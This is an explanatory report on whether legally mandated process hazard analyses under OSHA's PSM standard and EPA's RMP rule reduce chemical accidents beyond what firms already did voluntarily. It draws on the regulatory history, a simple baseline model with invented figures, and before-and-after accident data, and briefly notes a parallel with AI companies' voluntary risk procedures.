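# Whether mandating hazard analyses reduces accidents when firms already perform them voluntarily

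## What a mandated hazard analysis requires, and what firms did before the law

A hazard analysis is a structured study of how an operation could cause harm, what guards against that harm and what the operator should change. Engineers carry out these studies on chemical plants, refineries, offshore platforms and food factories. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required them for many chemical processes since 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a second rule in 1996 to protect people who live near the plants. Many large companies were already doing hazard analyses when the rules arrived, so it is hard to tell what the rules contributed. A plant that does an analysis under the law might have done one anyway.

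### One line of a hazard and operability study

One of the best-known methods is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through the design drawings one pipe or vessel at a time. For each, it combines a quantity such as flow, temperature or pressure with a guide word such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". Each combination describes a deviation, such as "no flow", and the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next.

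The line below is an invented example. It concerns a reactor in which two chemicals give off heat as they combine, and cooling water in an outer jacket carries the heat away.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | No flow of cooling water to the jacket |
| Cause | The cooling pump stops, or a fitter leaves a valve shut after maintenance |
| Consequence | The reactor overheats, the reaction speeds up, the pressure opens the relief valve and toxic vapour escapes |
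| Safeguard | A high-temperature alarm, after which an operator stops the feed by hand; the relief valve |
| Recommendation | Fit a flow switch that stops the feed automatically when the cooling water stops |
| Owner and date | The plant's instrument engineer, by 30 June |

The exercise is useful because it helps the team notice the limits of the safeguards. The alarm helps only if somebody hears it and acts within minutes, and the relief valve protects the vessel by releasing vapour that is hazardous to people. The team therefore recommends installing a switch. The instrument engineer closes the recommendation by recording either that the switch is in place and works or why the plant chose another remedy.

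If a hazard analysis recommends adding a switch to a reactor, the reactor is no safer until someone installs it. A plant can be good at hazard analysis but poor at follow-through, meaning making the changes that the analysis recommends, or the reverse.

### The accidents behind the law

The European Economic Community acted first, adopting the Seveso Directive on major industrial hazards after several large accidents in the 1970s, including the explosion at Flixborough, England, and the dioxin release at Seveso, Italy. In the United States, the turning point was the 1984 release of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the published rule and its preamble, describes the agency's response. OSHA investigated American producers and users of the same chemical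 and concluded that its standards dealt with routine exposure and did little about large sudden releases. In August 1985, a release at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. OSHA then carried out special inspections and concluded that inspectors had to examine how a plant was managed as well as its equipment.

In October 1989 an explosion at the Phillips chemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, killed 24 people and injured 132, by OSHA's count. The agency proposed a rule in July 1990. Four months later Congress amended the Clean Air Act to order OSHA to issue such a rule and give EPA a similar task. OSHA's rule took effect on 26 May 1992.

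### What the PSM standard requires

OSHA's process safety management (PSM) standard applies to processes that hold a listed chemical at or above a set quantity, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid, with exceptions such as retail sites and oil and gas drilling. Its central requirement is that plants perform a process hazard analysis (PHA) on each covered process. It also sets requirements for operating procedures, training, equipment maintenance, changes to the process, accident investigation and more. Any fall in accidents after 1992 would therefore be evidence about the standard as a whole, and only indirectly about PHAs.

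OSHA's 1992 requirements for process hazard analyses (PHAs) are still in force, although according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*, the agency has been working on a revision since 2013. The current requirements appear in *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

A team with expertise in engineering and process operations must perform the analysis. It must include at least one employee who knows the particular process and one member who knows the method being used. OSHA declined to require a union representative on the team and instead required employers to consult employees and their representatives. The team may use a HAZOP, a checklist, a "what-if" session, a combination of checklist and what-if, a failure mode and effects analysis (which takes each component and asks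 how it could fail) or a fault tree (which starts from the accident and works back to its causes). It may also use any appropriate equivalent, an option OSHA added after Exxon and others objected that a closed list would stop a young field from developing.

Whatever the method, the PHA must cover:

- the hazards of the process and any earlier incident that could have been catastrophic
- the engineering and administrative controls, and what happens if they fail
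- the siting of the facility and human factors
- a qualitative evaluation of the possible effects on workers.

OSHA added the word "qualitative" during the rulemaking, after Chevron and Mobil worried that the draft's "consequence analysis" might require them to calculate accident probabilities or model vapour clouds. OSHA agreed that it should not. Plants therefore have a lot of room to decide how deep their analyses go. One team can spend weeks on a unit and another an afternoon with a checklist, and both plants can comply if each can defend its method as appropriate to the complexity of the process.

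OSHA's draft rule required employers to implement the hazard analysis team's recommendations. The Fertilizer Institute replied that teams have no time to research each recommendation and must be free to make broad ones that may turn out to be wrong. A trade body for smaller chemical makers added that further study often leads to a better fix. OSHA accepted these objections. The final rule requires employers to "resolve" each recommendation in a timely manner, document the resolution and keep a written schedule for any action they decide to take. OSHA expected plants to finish most actions within one to two years. This seems a sensible compromise, since teams would learn to recommend very little if employers had to implement everything. But a plant can comply by rejecting a recommendation in writing, so a record of resolved recommendations does not by itself show that anything in the plant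 changed.

The employer must update and revalidate the PHA at least every five years. Pennzoil and the American Petroleum Institute supported that interval on the understanding that the team could review and update the old study rather than start over, and OSHA did not object to that reading. The employer must keep the PHA and the record of resolutions for the life of the process. The PHA provisions do not require the employer to send the study to OSHA.

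### What the RMP rule adds

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), known as the RMP rule, requires each covered site to file a risk management plan (RMP). The rule sorts processes into three levels and sets stricter duties at each higher level.

| Level | Which processes | Prevention duties | Sites EPA expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | No release with offsite consequences in five years, and no members of the public within reach of a worst-case release | Certify that no additional steps are necessary | about 360 |
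| Program 2 | All processes outside Programs 1 and 3 | A shorter list, with a "hazard review" in place of a PHA | 40,200 |
| Program 3 | Processes under the PSM standard, or in one of nine industries such as refining and pulp | Nearly the same as the PSM standard, PHA included | 25,500 |

Sites at every program level must analyze a worst-case scenario using assumptions that EPA specified in detail. The operator assumes that the largest quantity in any one vessel or pipe escapes. In this scenario, most toxic gases escape within ten minutes, toxic liquids spill at once and evaporate from a shallow pool, and flammable substances form a cloud that explodes. The operator then calculates how far the harm would reach and estimates how many people live within that distance. Program 2 and 3 sites must also analyze at least one less extreme scenario. Every site also reports its serious accidents from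 the past five years.

All of this goes into the plan, which the operator files with EPA and renews at least every five years. The first plans were due in June 1999. About 12,000 facilities had plans at the end of 2019 (EPA, 2020), compared with the 66,100 sites EPA had expected in 1996. EPA amended the rule in 2017 and 2024, both times changing the prevention duties and the public's access to information (EPA, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2017, 2024).

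The 1996 rule added little hazard analysis at plants already under the PSM standard. EPA accepted PHAs done for OSHA and expected plants that complied with the PSM standard to need no further steps on prevention. It estimated that only about 370 Program 3 processes fell outside OSHA's rule. For plants already under the standard, the new rule mainly required them to disclose a worst case, an accident record and a filed plan to neighbours and local officials. EPA intended this disclosure to help improve safety, on the view that "regulatory requirements, by themselves, will not guarantee safety". Estimates of the effect of compulsory hazard analysis that rely on the RMP rule need to account for the fact that the analysis was already compulsory at the most hazardous plants.

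### Regulation that requires a plan

Both rules require a firm to study its own risks but let it choose most of the remedies. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach and classified rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they intervene. Technology-based regulation intervenes when the firm acts, by prescribing equipment or methods, such as a flow switch on every reactor of a given type. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage, by setting a required result, such as a limit on the amount of a chemical in the air that workers breathe. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to identify its hazards, decide how to control them and write down procedures for doing so.

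Coglianese and Lazer argue that this last approach is most useful where the other two work badly. A regulator cannot easily prescribe equipment when plants differ widely or change quickly, or require a result that is hard to measure. Both problems arise with chemical accidents. A refinery has little in common with a water-treatment works, and catastrophic releases are so rare that a few years without one is weak evidence of a plant's safety. Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, had made a similar point to OSHA about prescribing equipment, citing the agency's own finding that detailed specifications tend to freeze technology.

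Such rules differ in how much they require after the planning. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write plans for using less of them, but not to carry the plans out. The PSM standard goes further by requiring firms to resolve recommendations and maintain equipment, but it lets them choose the remedy. The approach therefore depends on what firms want to find. Coglianese and Lazer observe that firms have their own reasons to manage hazards, since a food company that makes its customers ill will not stay in business long. These reasons, in their view, only partly overlap with the public interest.

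### What firms did before 1992

By the time OSHA wrote its rule, American industry had already developed much of its own guidance on process safety. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985, the year after Bhopal, and the Center became known for its guidance on process safety management. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body behind the voluntary Responsible Care code, produced a report to teach its members systematic methods of process safety analysis. In January 1990 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 750, a guide to managing process hazards. Marathon Oil told OSHA that it had begun to adopt this practice voluntarily and would need at least five years to finish.

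OSHA borrowed freely from this work. Organization Resources Counselors had recommended the management approach and supplied the definition of a "catastrophic release", and a provision on missing technical records follows the wording of Recommended Practice 750. The agency also accepted any PHA that a plant had completed since May 1987 if it met the new requirements. A company that had followed industry guidance closely was therefore already doing something very similar to what the 1992 law required.

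Some of what looks like voluntary practice may have been early compliance. Delaware, California and New Jersey had passed their own process safety laws. Elsewhere, OSHA could cite employers under its general duty clause, which requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and it relied on industry standards to support such citations. A firm that ignored industry guidance in 1990 was therefore already taking some legal risk, and from July of that year it could also read the draft federal rule.

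OSHA counted 24,939 affected establishments, excluding those in the three states with their own laws. It estimated current practice from its own survey data, a survey by a chemical engineering magazine and the rulemaking record. In its summary of the economic analysis, OSHA reported that no affected industry was in full compliance, that compliance exceeded 75 percent "among some establishments for some specific provisions", and that larger firms generally complied more than smaller ones, though in many industries the difference was small. The summary doesn't include an overall compliance rate or a separate figure for process hazard analyses.

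OSHA expected compliance to cost $888.7 million a year for the first five years, including $470.8 million for PHAs, or roughly $19,000 a year per establishment. It expected costs to fall by more than half afterwards, largely because plants would have finished analysing their existing processes. These estimates suggest that most plants did not already have acceptable PHAs, since the cost would otherwise have been much lower. Industry comments suggest the same. The American Petroleum Institute thought there were too few experienced people to complete the studies in under seven years, and a refiners' cooperative doubted that it could analyse all its units in under five. Companies that wanted a later deadline had a motive to exaggerate the time they needed, but firms that had already finished their analyses would have had little reason to ask for so long.

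OSHA cited "substantial current compliance" as evidence that the rule was feasible, but argued that the rule was still necessary because the voluntary standards were too limited in scope and approach to protect all workers. It also forecast that full compliance would cut deaths and injuries by 80 percent, which implies that existing practice left much room for improvement. These claims can both be true if practice was uneven. Most likely, methods were widely known, the leading firms were partway through applying them, and few had finished. Four years later, EPA still assumed that many plants under the PSM standard were improving their programmes after reaching initial compliance.

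### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A hypothetical example shows why firms' practices before the law matter. Suppose 75 of 100 similar plants already do good hazard analyses, and that a plant has one accident per decade with such an analysis and two without. The plants then have 125 accidents per decade in total. A law that gets the other 25 plants to do good analyses lowers the total to 100.

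In the example, hazard analysis halves accidents. Requiring it reduces the industry's total by only a fifth, because most plants already performed it. The 75 plants that did so have as many accidents after the law as before.

The example assumes that last zero. Real plants might do better analyses once an inspector can read them, or act on more of the recommendations, or do neither. Finding out requires knowing the voluntary baseline, which is the hazard analysis that firms would do, and how well they would do it, if no law required it. The added effect of a mandate is the difference between accidents under the mandate and accidents under that baseline. Comparing plants that analyse their hazards with plants that do not cannot measure this effect. Neither can comparing an industry's accident totals before and after a law, unless somebody also recorded which plants were already analysing their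 hazards. OSHA's estimates from 1992 are too imprecise for that purpose.

The same question now applies to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several of them published their own procedures for assessing severe risks before any law required it. Since 2025, some laws have made parts of that practice mandatory, and the effect of those laws depends on what the companies would have done without them.

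## How a mandate could change safety among firms that already comply

A legal duty to analyse hazards can improve or worsen safety at a plant that already analyses them. The effect depends largely on why the plant did the analyses voluntarily and what its managers did with the results.

### When a planning rule should work

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a government cannot afford to gather all the information it would need to prescribe exactly the right equipment for every plant or set exactly the right limit on every harm, especially where plants differ widely and the harm is hard to measure. In those cases the firm knows far more than the regulator about what could go wrong, and a planning rule draws on that knowledge.

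What a firm learns from a hazard analysis protects the public only if the firm uses it for that purpose. A rule that requires firms to plan for hazards is therefore most promising when a firm gains something from safety, but less than society does. A firm whose interests were the same as the public's would need no law, while one whose interests didn't overlap with the public's at all would fill in the forms and do as little as possible.

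Coglianese and Lazer model this as a two-stage decision. First, the firm decides whether to study its hazards. Suppose the study has a 10 percent chance of finding a change worth $1 million to the firm and a 90 percent chance of finding nothing profitable. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm does the study if it costs less than that. Second, once it has paid for the study, the firm decides which changes to make, and it makes only those that pay for themselves. Penalties can alter either decision, which gives four cases.

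| Would the firm study its hazards without a law? | Would it then make the changes? | What the regulator has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | The study |
| Yes | No | The changes |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. A food company, for example, has some reason to keep its products clean, but investigators find it hard to trace an illness to one factory, so the company escapes much of the cost of a mistake.

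For firms that already comply, the first and third cases matter most. Both kinds of firm have a hazard analysis on file before the law takes effect, so a survey that counted analyses would record them as the same. A law that only requires a study would change little at either, but one that enforces the recommended changes could do a lot of good at a firm that studies its hazards and then doesn't act on the results. Most plants probably fit both cases, since one HAZOP can produce dozens of recommendations, only some of which pay for themselves.

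The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by an expert committee of the US National Academies, argues that because most firms already had some kind of safety management system, the benefit of a mandate is only the extra reduction in risk from whatever they changed. The committee gives the example of offshore drilling, where many contractors in American waters are international firms that had followed similar British requirements for years. It is hard to tell whether the later American rule changed anything they did.

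### How a mandate could prevent accidents

The most obvious gain comes from firms that do no analysis. Skipping it can be sensible for the firm. A study that costs $150,000 and has an expected payoff of $100,000 is a bad investment, even if it would also prevent injuries to neighbours that never appear in the firm's accounts. Once a law has forced the firm to pay for the study, though, the firm has every reason to make any changes that prove profitable. The Massachusetts planning law on toxic chemicals relies on this incentive. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. That is encouraging, but the facilities were reporting on themselves, and a plant that completed one small project out of twenty would count.

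Newcomers may also lack the skill to do hazard analyses well. The Transportation Research Board found that small pipeline operators often had no specialists in risk analysis and preferred rules that told them exactly what to do. The federal pipeline regulator worked with these operators on a computer program that helps them write a plan. A mandate can bring such help, which may matter as much to a small firm as the requirement itself.

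A mandate can also raise poor analyses to a minimum standard. The PSM standard, for example, requires teams that used to ignore human factors to consider them. How much this improves the analysis depends on who checks it. For companies that run interstate gas lines, the same pipeline regulator gives its own auditors a 132-page manual, which requires them to verify, for instance, that the operator considered how separate threats might combine. For local gas distributors, it gives state inspectors an 11-page form with about 50 questions, mostly answered yes or no, such as whether the written procedures contain a method for ranking risks. A distributor with a bad method can truthfully answer yes. Some of the difference between the manual and the form is due to the simpler rules for distributors.

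A compulsory hazard analysis can fall far below the required minimum, as American food regulation shows. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a processor lists what could contaminate its food at each stage, chooses the points at which it can control the danger and sets a limit for each. The Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversees. According to Coglianese and Lazer, these inspectors could judge whether a plant was following its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them, 42 because of an incomplete hazard analysis. The rule was only a few years old and the sample covered less than 1 percent of plants, so the proportion may have been different elsewhere or later. But daily inspection had not been enough to produce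 complete analyses at those 42 plants.

A mandate may also keep firms from abandoning hazard analysis. The work is easy to cut because the firm pays for it this year, while the accident it prevents might otherwise have happened twenty years from now. The Transportation Research Board says managers may discount such an accident because insurance would cover part of the loss, bankruptcy would cap it, and they may have moved on by then. A legal duty to revalidate the analysis every five years makes the work harder to postpone. It also protects careful firms from competitors that save money by skipping the work. The Board adds that vigilance tends to fade under any kind of regulation, so a mandate may slow the decline without stopping it.

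Requiring firms to act on their analyses might achieve more than any of this, at least where firms have already found their hazards but have not installed the remedy because they decided it costs them more than it is worth. To enforce such a requirement, a regulator has to see the data behind a plan, judge whether the plan fits the data and inspect the plant, and few regulators have the staff to do so. Britain and Norway moved towards this offshore by replacing inspectors who worked from checklists with engineers who visit the platforms and verify with managers that the promised work is under way. The PSM standard's duty to "resolve" recommendations is weaker, since a plant can resolve one by rejecting it. Enforcement helps only if plants are leaving useful recommendations undone, and accident investigations can help establish whether they are.

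Finally, a mandate can expose the work to people outside the firm. A 1986 American law required companies to publish how much of each toxic substance they released. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, report that some managers were shocked to find their companies at or near the top of the resulting list of polluters, and that their firms responded by setting goals, training staff and monitoring releases. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, explain that such disclosure works through public scrutiny or customers who buy elsewhere.

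Many hazard analysis mandates make little information public. A plant keeps its process hazard analysis (PHA) on site, Massachusetts treats firms' plans as confidential, and North Sea operators show their safety cases (documented arguments that an installation is acceptably safe) only to the regulator. The plan that firms must file under the Risk Management Program (RMP) rule discloses more, but it doesn't include the PHA. Some rules use private auditors instead of public disclosure. Coglianese and Lazer point out that an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be slightly more lenient than a government inspector.

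### How a mandate could fail or do harm

The most common worry is that firms will write the analysis to satisfy the inspector. People in the offshore industry call this "pencil-whipping", which the Transportation Research Board describes as extensive documentation that may have little to do with practice. The way regulators inspect can encourage it. In the early years of HACCP, the Food and Drug Administration visited each fish processor about once a year and examined a single product line. During about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could only review the paperwork. Processors therefore had a reason to keep good records regardless of how they handled hazards in practice.

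A mandate could make hazard analyses less candid at a firm that already does them well. Engineers who write a study for their own use can say that an alarm is useless because nobody hears it. If they expect an inspector to read the study, they may describe the problem more cautiously, and the next shift may not understand it.

The paperwork also takes time from other safety work. The American Petroleum Institute had warned OSHA that experienced analysts were scarce, and the engineers who lead hazard studies often also investigate near misses and review plant changes. The Transportation Research Board raises the possibility that attention to formal management systems could slow progress made by other means, such as better communication, but it offers this as a research question and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The loss would probably be greatest at firms with good analyses, since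 they gain least from the extra documentation.

A more serious problem is that a firm may prefer not to find or record a hazard that will be expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer take the firm with a 10 percent chance of discovering a change worth $1 million, and add a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a change that benefits only the public. The regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on that change. The expected payoff falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, which gives a firm that would have studied its hazards voluntarily a reason not to.

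A law can require a firm to conduct a hazard analysis, but it is much harder to require that the team look carefully. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the dangers only an insider would notice may also be the easiest to leave out of the report. According to the Transportation Research Board, harsh punishment for missing an internal goal may lead a firm to set easier goals. Fear of liability after a disaster may make a firm plan more carefully, but fear that the plan will be used against it in court may make it plan less ambitiously.

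Enforcing recommendations is probably the most effective way for a mandate to help firms that already analyse their hazards, but it also gives their teams the strongest reason to recommend less. OSHA faced this conflict when it settled on the word "resolve", and it isn't obvious that a stricter rule would prevent more accidents.

Firms can also avoid the federal chemical rules by keeping less than the threshold quantity on site. According to the Transportation Research Board, a 1998 study by Chinander and colleagues found that some smaller firms stored chemicals elsewhere to stay below the limit, and that some of this storage was unsafe. Holding a smaller stock can improve safety because less can escape, but moving the excess to a nearby shed does not. In either case the site leaves the regulated group, so accidents at regulated sites could fall even if the danger had only moved.

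### Adding up the effects

Some of these effects concern newcomers and others concern firms that already do the work, so the total depends on how many firms there are of each kind. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *v* is the share of plants that would analyse their hazards without a law.
- *r* is the proportion of accidents that a full-quality analysis prevents, including the changes that follow from it.
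- *q* is the share of that reduction that these existing performers would achieve without the mandate.
- *q′* is the share they achieve with it.
- *m* is the share that newcomers achieve once the law makes them start.

Count the accidents at a plant with no hazard analysis as 1. Without the mandate, an existing performer has 1 − *qr* accidents and every other plant has 1. The average across the industry is

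*v*(1 − *qr*) + (1 − *v*) = 1 − *vqr*.

With the mandate, the average is

*v*(1 − *q′r*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *mr*).

The added effect of the mandate is the difference between the two averages. Dividing it by the first average gives the proportional fall in accidents:

**r[(1 − v)m + v(q′ − q)] / (1 − vqr)**

In the square brackets, (1 − *v*)*m* is the contribution of firms that start doing hazard analyses because of the mandate, and *v*(*q′* − *q*) is the change among firms that already did them, which can be negative. The denominator is the number of accidents that remain after voluntary analyses have prevented some.

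Suppose that a full-quality analysis prevents 40 percent of accidents (*r* = 0.4) and that newcomers' analyses are half as effective (*m* = 0.5). These and the other values in the table are invented. The table describes an industry that would have 1,000 accidents a decade if no firm analysed hazards.

| Situation | Accidents without the mandate | Accidents with it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plant would analyse without a law (*v* = 0) | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |
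| Most already do (*v* = 0.8, *q* = 0.75), and their work stays the same (*q′* = 0.75) | 760 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Most already do, and their work improves (*q′* = 0.9) | 760 | 672 | 11.6% |
| Most already do, and their work gets worse (*q′* = 0.65) | 760 | 752 | 1.1% |

The same law reduces accidents by a fifth in one industry and by about a twentieth in another because most plants in the second already did hazard analyses. Its effect on each plant that starts doing them is the same in both industries.

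When most plants already analyse their hazards, a modest change in the quality of their work can matter about as much as the newcomers' analyses. In the third row of the table, better work by existing performers prevents 48 accidents and the newcomers' analyses prevent 40. Perfect analyses at all of the newcomers' plants would prevent 80. But the mandate would increase the number of accidents if existing performers lost more than a sixth of their benefit to paperwork or caution, which would take *q′* below 0.625.

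The formula assumes that plants are equally dangerous apart from their hazard analyses, which is unlikely. If the plants that do no analysis have twice the underlying accident rate of the others, the reduction in the second row of the table is 8.3 percent instead of 5.3 percent. The formula also counts every accident alike, so it can't show whether a mandate prevents rare catastrophes or frequent small leaks. Leaving sites that drop below a legal threshold out of the totals would make the result look better than it is. Most of the effects in the table are so small that detecting them in rare accidents would require records from a great many plants.

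### Why last year's practice is the wrong baseline

The values of *v* and *q* have to describe what firms would have done without the law, which nobody can observe once the law exists. Estimates based on what firms did the year before can be too high or too low. Coglianese and Lazer warn that researchers need to be clear about this comparison, and they describe the before-and-after figures in their own article as a limited estimate.

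Using the share of firms that analysed their hazards just before a mandate as the baseline understates its effect if some of them acted because they expected it. American chemical companies drew up their Responsible Care programme at around the time Congress was debating the chemical accident provisions of the Clean Air Act, and Coglianese and Nash note how much the two had in common. Carrigan and Harrington observe that firms often regulate themselves to dissuade a regulator from imposing something stricter. Suppose that 80 percent of plants were analysing their hazards the year before a law, but 30 percent of all plants did so only because they expected the law. Without the prospect of a law, the share would have been 50 percent. With the values used above, and existing performers' work unchanged, the industry would have had 850 accidents without the law and has 720 with it. The law therefore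 reduces accidents by 15.3 percent, but an analyst who used the previous year's 80 percent as the baseline would report 5.3 percent.

The opposite mistake is to credit the law with analyses that firms would have adopted anyway. Customers can demand such practices. Coglianese and Nash report that Ford told its main suppliers they would have to adopt an international standard for environmental management from 2003. Insurers and foreign regulators can apply similar pressure. Suppose half of all plants analysed their hazards the year before the law, and such pressure would have raised the share to 80 percent within a few years. Accidents fall from 850 to 720, so the law appears to have cut them by 15.3 percent. But they would have fallen to 760 without it, so the law only reduced them from 760 to 720, or by 5.3 percent.

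The quality of analyses can also decline. Suppose 80 percent of plants in an industry already do hazard analyses, and without a mandate their analyses would have slipped from achieving 0.75 of the possible benefit to 0.5. The industry would then have had 840 accidents. A mandate that only keeps those plants' work at its old standard reduces accidents by 14.3 percent, although a comparison with the year before would find no change in what those plants did.

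Where firms adopted a practice to head off a law, the baseline also depends on whether the threat of legislation remains. A legislator deciding how to vote needs to know what firms would do if the bill failed. Some might relax their efforts, while others might continue in case the bill came back. Their behavior while the bill was pending is a poor guide to how many would do each.

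## Accident records before and after the mandates

When OSHA and EPA issued their rules, both forecast how far accidents would fall. Plants have since reported accidents to EPA for long enough to compare the record with those forecasts. Reported accidents fell by about a fifth between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, and have fallen further since. It is much harder to tell how much of the decline the mandates caused, mainly because nobody collected comparable reports before the mandates began.

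### What the agencies expected

OSHA estimated that major accidents involving hazardous materials killed an average of 330 people a year between 1983 and 1990 and left 1,918 injured or ill. These figures exclude the three states with their own laws. OSHA took them from one of its databases and adjusted them using the work of two consultancies. It then forecast the effect of the PSM standard over two five-year periods.

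| Period after the standard took effect | Reduction in risk | Deaths avoided each year | Injuries and illnesses avoided each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | 40% | 132 | 767 |
| Years 6–10 | 80% | 264 | 1,534 |

The 80 percent reduction was therefore a forecast for the years starting in 1997, when the last of the initial PHAs were due. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) describes it as a reduction within five years, but OSHA's figure for the first five years was 40 percent. OSHA's summary of the benefits gives both percentages without deriving them.

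OSHA forecast these reductions relative to the 1983–90 average. Much of the industry's own guidance on process safety appeared during or after those years, so some plants were probably becoming safer before the standard took effect. The forecast reductions would include that improvement as well as any due to the standard.

OSHA also expected the standard to save plants money by preventing property damage and lost production. It estimated the savings at $719.9 million a year at first and $1.44 billion a year from the sixth year, when it expected compliance to cost $466.8 million a year. Managers who believed those figures would have had a financial reason to adopt the practices without a mandate. OSHA argued that private markets lacked information about the risks and that part of the cost of an accident fell on people outside the firm. But if OSHA was right about the savings, more firms would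 probably have adopted the practices anyway as the evidence spread. The standard's added effect would then have shrunk over time, even as accident totals improved.

EPA had to forecast how much accident damage its RMP rule would prevent beyond what OSHA's PSM standard would. According to Kleindorfer and colleagues, EPA assumed that the PSM standard would prevent 50 percent of the damage and considered 80 percent optimistic. It also reasoned that firms do the most cost-effective safety work first, so each further dollar achieves less. It assumed that if current spending had halved the damage, doubling that spending would halve what remained. Out of every $100 of damage before the two rules, EPA therefore credited the PSM standard with preventing $50 and its own rule with preventing another $25.

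EPA had little data and called this a simple assumption. Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, also expected large reductions. But the reasoning fits poorly with EPA's view that plants complying with the PSM standard would need no further steps on prevention, because those plants would have no clear reason to double their spending.

### The Wharton–EPA comparison

The study by Kleindorfer and colleagues came out of an agreement between EPA and the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, and one of its five authors worked at EPA. It used the five-year accident histories in plants' risk management plans. Most plants filed their first plan in 1999 or 2000 and renewed it in 2004 or 2005.

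The researchers compared the two accident histories of the 10,446 plants that filed both times and were still registered at the end of 2005. Following the same plants avoids mistaking a change in the mix of plants for a change in safety. The statistical model for the main comparisons also accounted for a few plants having many accidents and tending to have them in both periods.

| Reported at the same 10,446 plants | First filing | Second filing | Change |
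|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with reportable consequences | 1,139 | 894 | −21.5% |
| Accidents with on-site consequences | 953 | 741 | −22% |
| Accidents that injured workers or contractors | 761 | 540 | −29% |
| Accidents with on-site property damage | 311 | 279 | −10%, not significant |
| Accidents with off-site consequences | 325 | 305 | −6%, not significant |
| Workers and contractors injured | 1,590 | 1,310 | −18%, not significant |
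| Deaths | 32 | 47 | +47%, too few to test |

One accident can appear in several rows. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall in the total number of accidents with consequences or in the number that injured workers. It could easily explain the small fall in accidents that affected people, property or the environment off site.

The off-site result is disappointing for a rule that EPA wrote mainly to protect the public, but it is also imprecise. A rough calculation that treats accidents as independent events puts the underlying change in off-site accidents between a fall of about 20 percent and a rise of about 10 percent. The off-site record therefore doesn't show an improvement, though it is consistent with one nearly as large as the overall fall.

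The overall fall was further below EPA's estimate than Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest. They note that it was not far short of the 25 percent that EPA had credited to its rule, but that figure was a share of the damage before either the rule or the PSM standard took effect. The first accident histories began in 1994, when the standard was already in force. By EPA's reasoning, the damage that remained at plants under the standard should have halved.

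It is unclear which forecast to apply to the whole group, because many of the plants were outside the PSM standard and those under it had until 1997 to finish their first PHAs. Kleindorfer and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and conclude that accidents fell less than EPA had predicted.

### How one explosion changes the estimated benefit

Kleindorfer and colleagues estimated the rule's monetary benefit by applying the values EPA had used in 1996 to the changes in deaths, injuries and on-site property damage between the two filings. The injuries counted include those to emergency responders and members of the public.

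| Change between the filings | Value of each | Benefit over five years, in 1996 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 15 more deaths | $5.4 million | −$81.0 million |
| 220 fewer injuries | $19,000 | +$4.2 million |
| Less on-site property damage | – | +$66.4 million |
| Total | | −$10.4 million |

The total is a loss of about $2.7 million a year when spread over five years and converted to 2007 dollars. Kleindorfer and colleagues treat this as a benefit close to zero. They estimate that complying with the rule cost about $23.4 million a year, having scaled down EPA's 1996 estimate because far fewer plants had filed than EPA expected. They warn that their figure is probably too low, since the plants that filed were more hazardous than EPA had assumed.

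The result depends heavily on one accident. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, a number equal to the entire increase in deaths between the two filings. Excluding the explosion would change the estimate from a small loss to a benefit of at least $19 million a year.

The explosion should be counted, as Kleindorfer and colleagues point out, because rare disasters are part of the risk. Such disasters also led Congress to ask for these rules. But because one explosion can change the estimate by more than $20 million a year, the estimate is weak evidence of what the rule achieved. The number of deaths is also a little uncertain, since the study's figure for deaths per plant implies about 27 in the first period, while its benefit calculation uses 32.

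Injuries follow a similar pattern. The number of workers injured per plant fell by 18 percent between the filings. Without the accident that injured the most workers in each period, the drop is 25 percent, and without the worst two, it is 32 percent. Most of the improvement was therefore in ordinary accidents, and a decline in those is weak evidence about the chance of another disaster like the one at Texas City.

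### Why reported accidents might have fallen

Yearly accidents at these plants rose from 1995 to 1998 and began to fall in 1999, the year the first plans were due. The simplest explanation is that the rule worked. Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest that plants may not have complied fully until well into 1999, which would fit a decline starting that year.

The earlier rise may be partly an artefact, which makes the timing less impressive. Some plants opened after 1995 and so had no accidents to report for the first years of the period. Others may have kept poor records of accidents that happened long before anyone required a list. Both problems make the first period look safer than it was, so the true fall between the periods could be larger than the reported one. The rule may also have begun to reduce accidents early. EPA published it in 1996, and any improvements plants made while preparing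 for 1999 would have lowered the first period's count.

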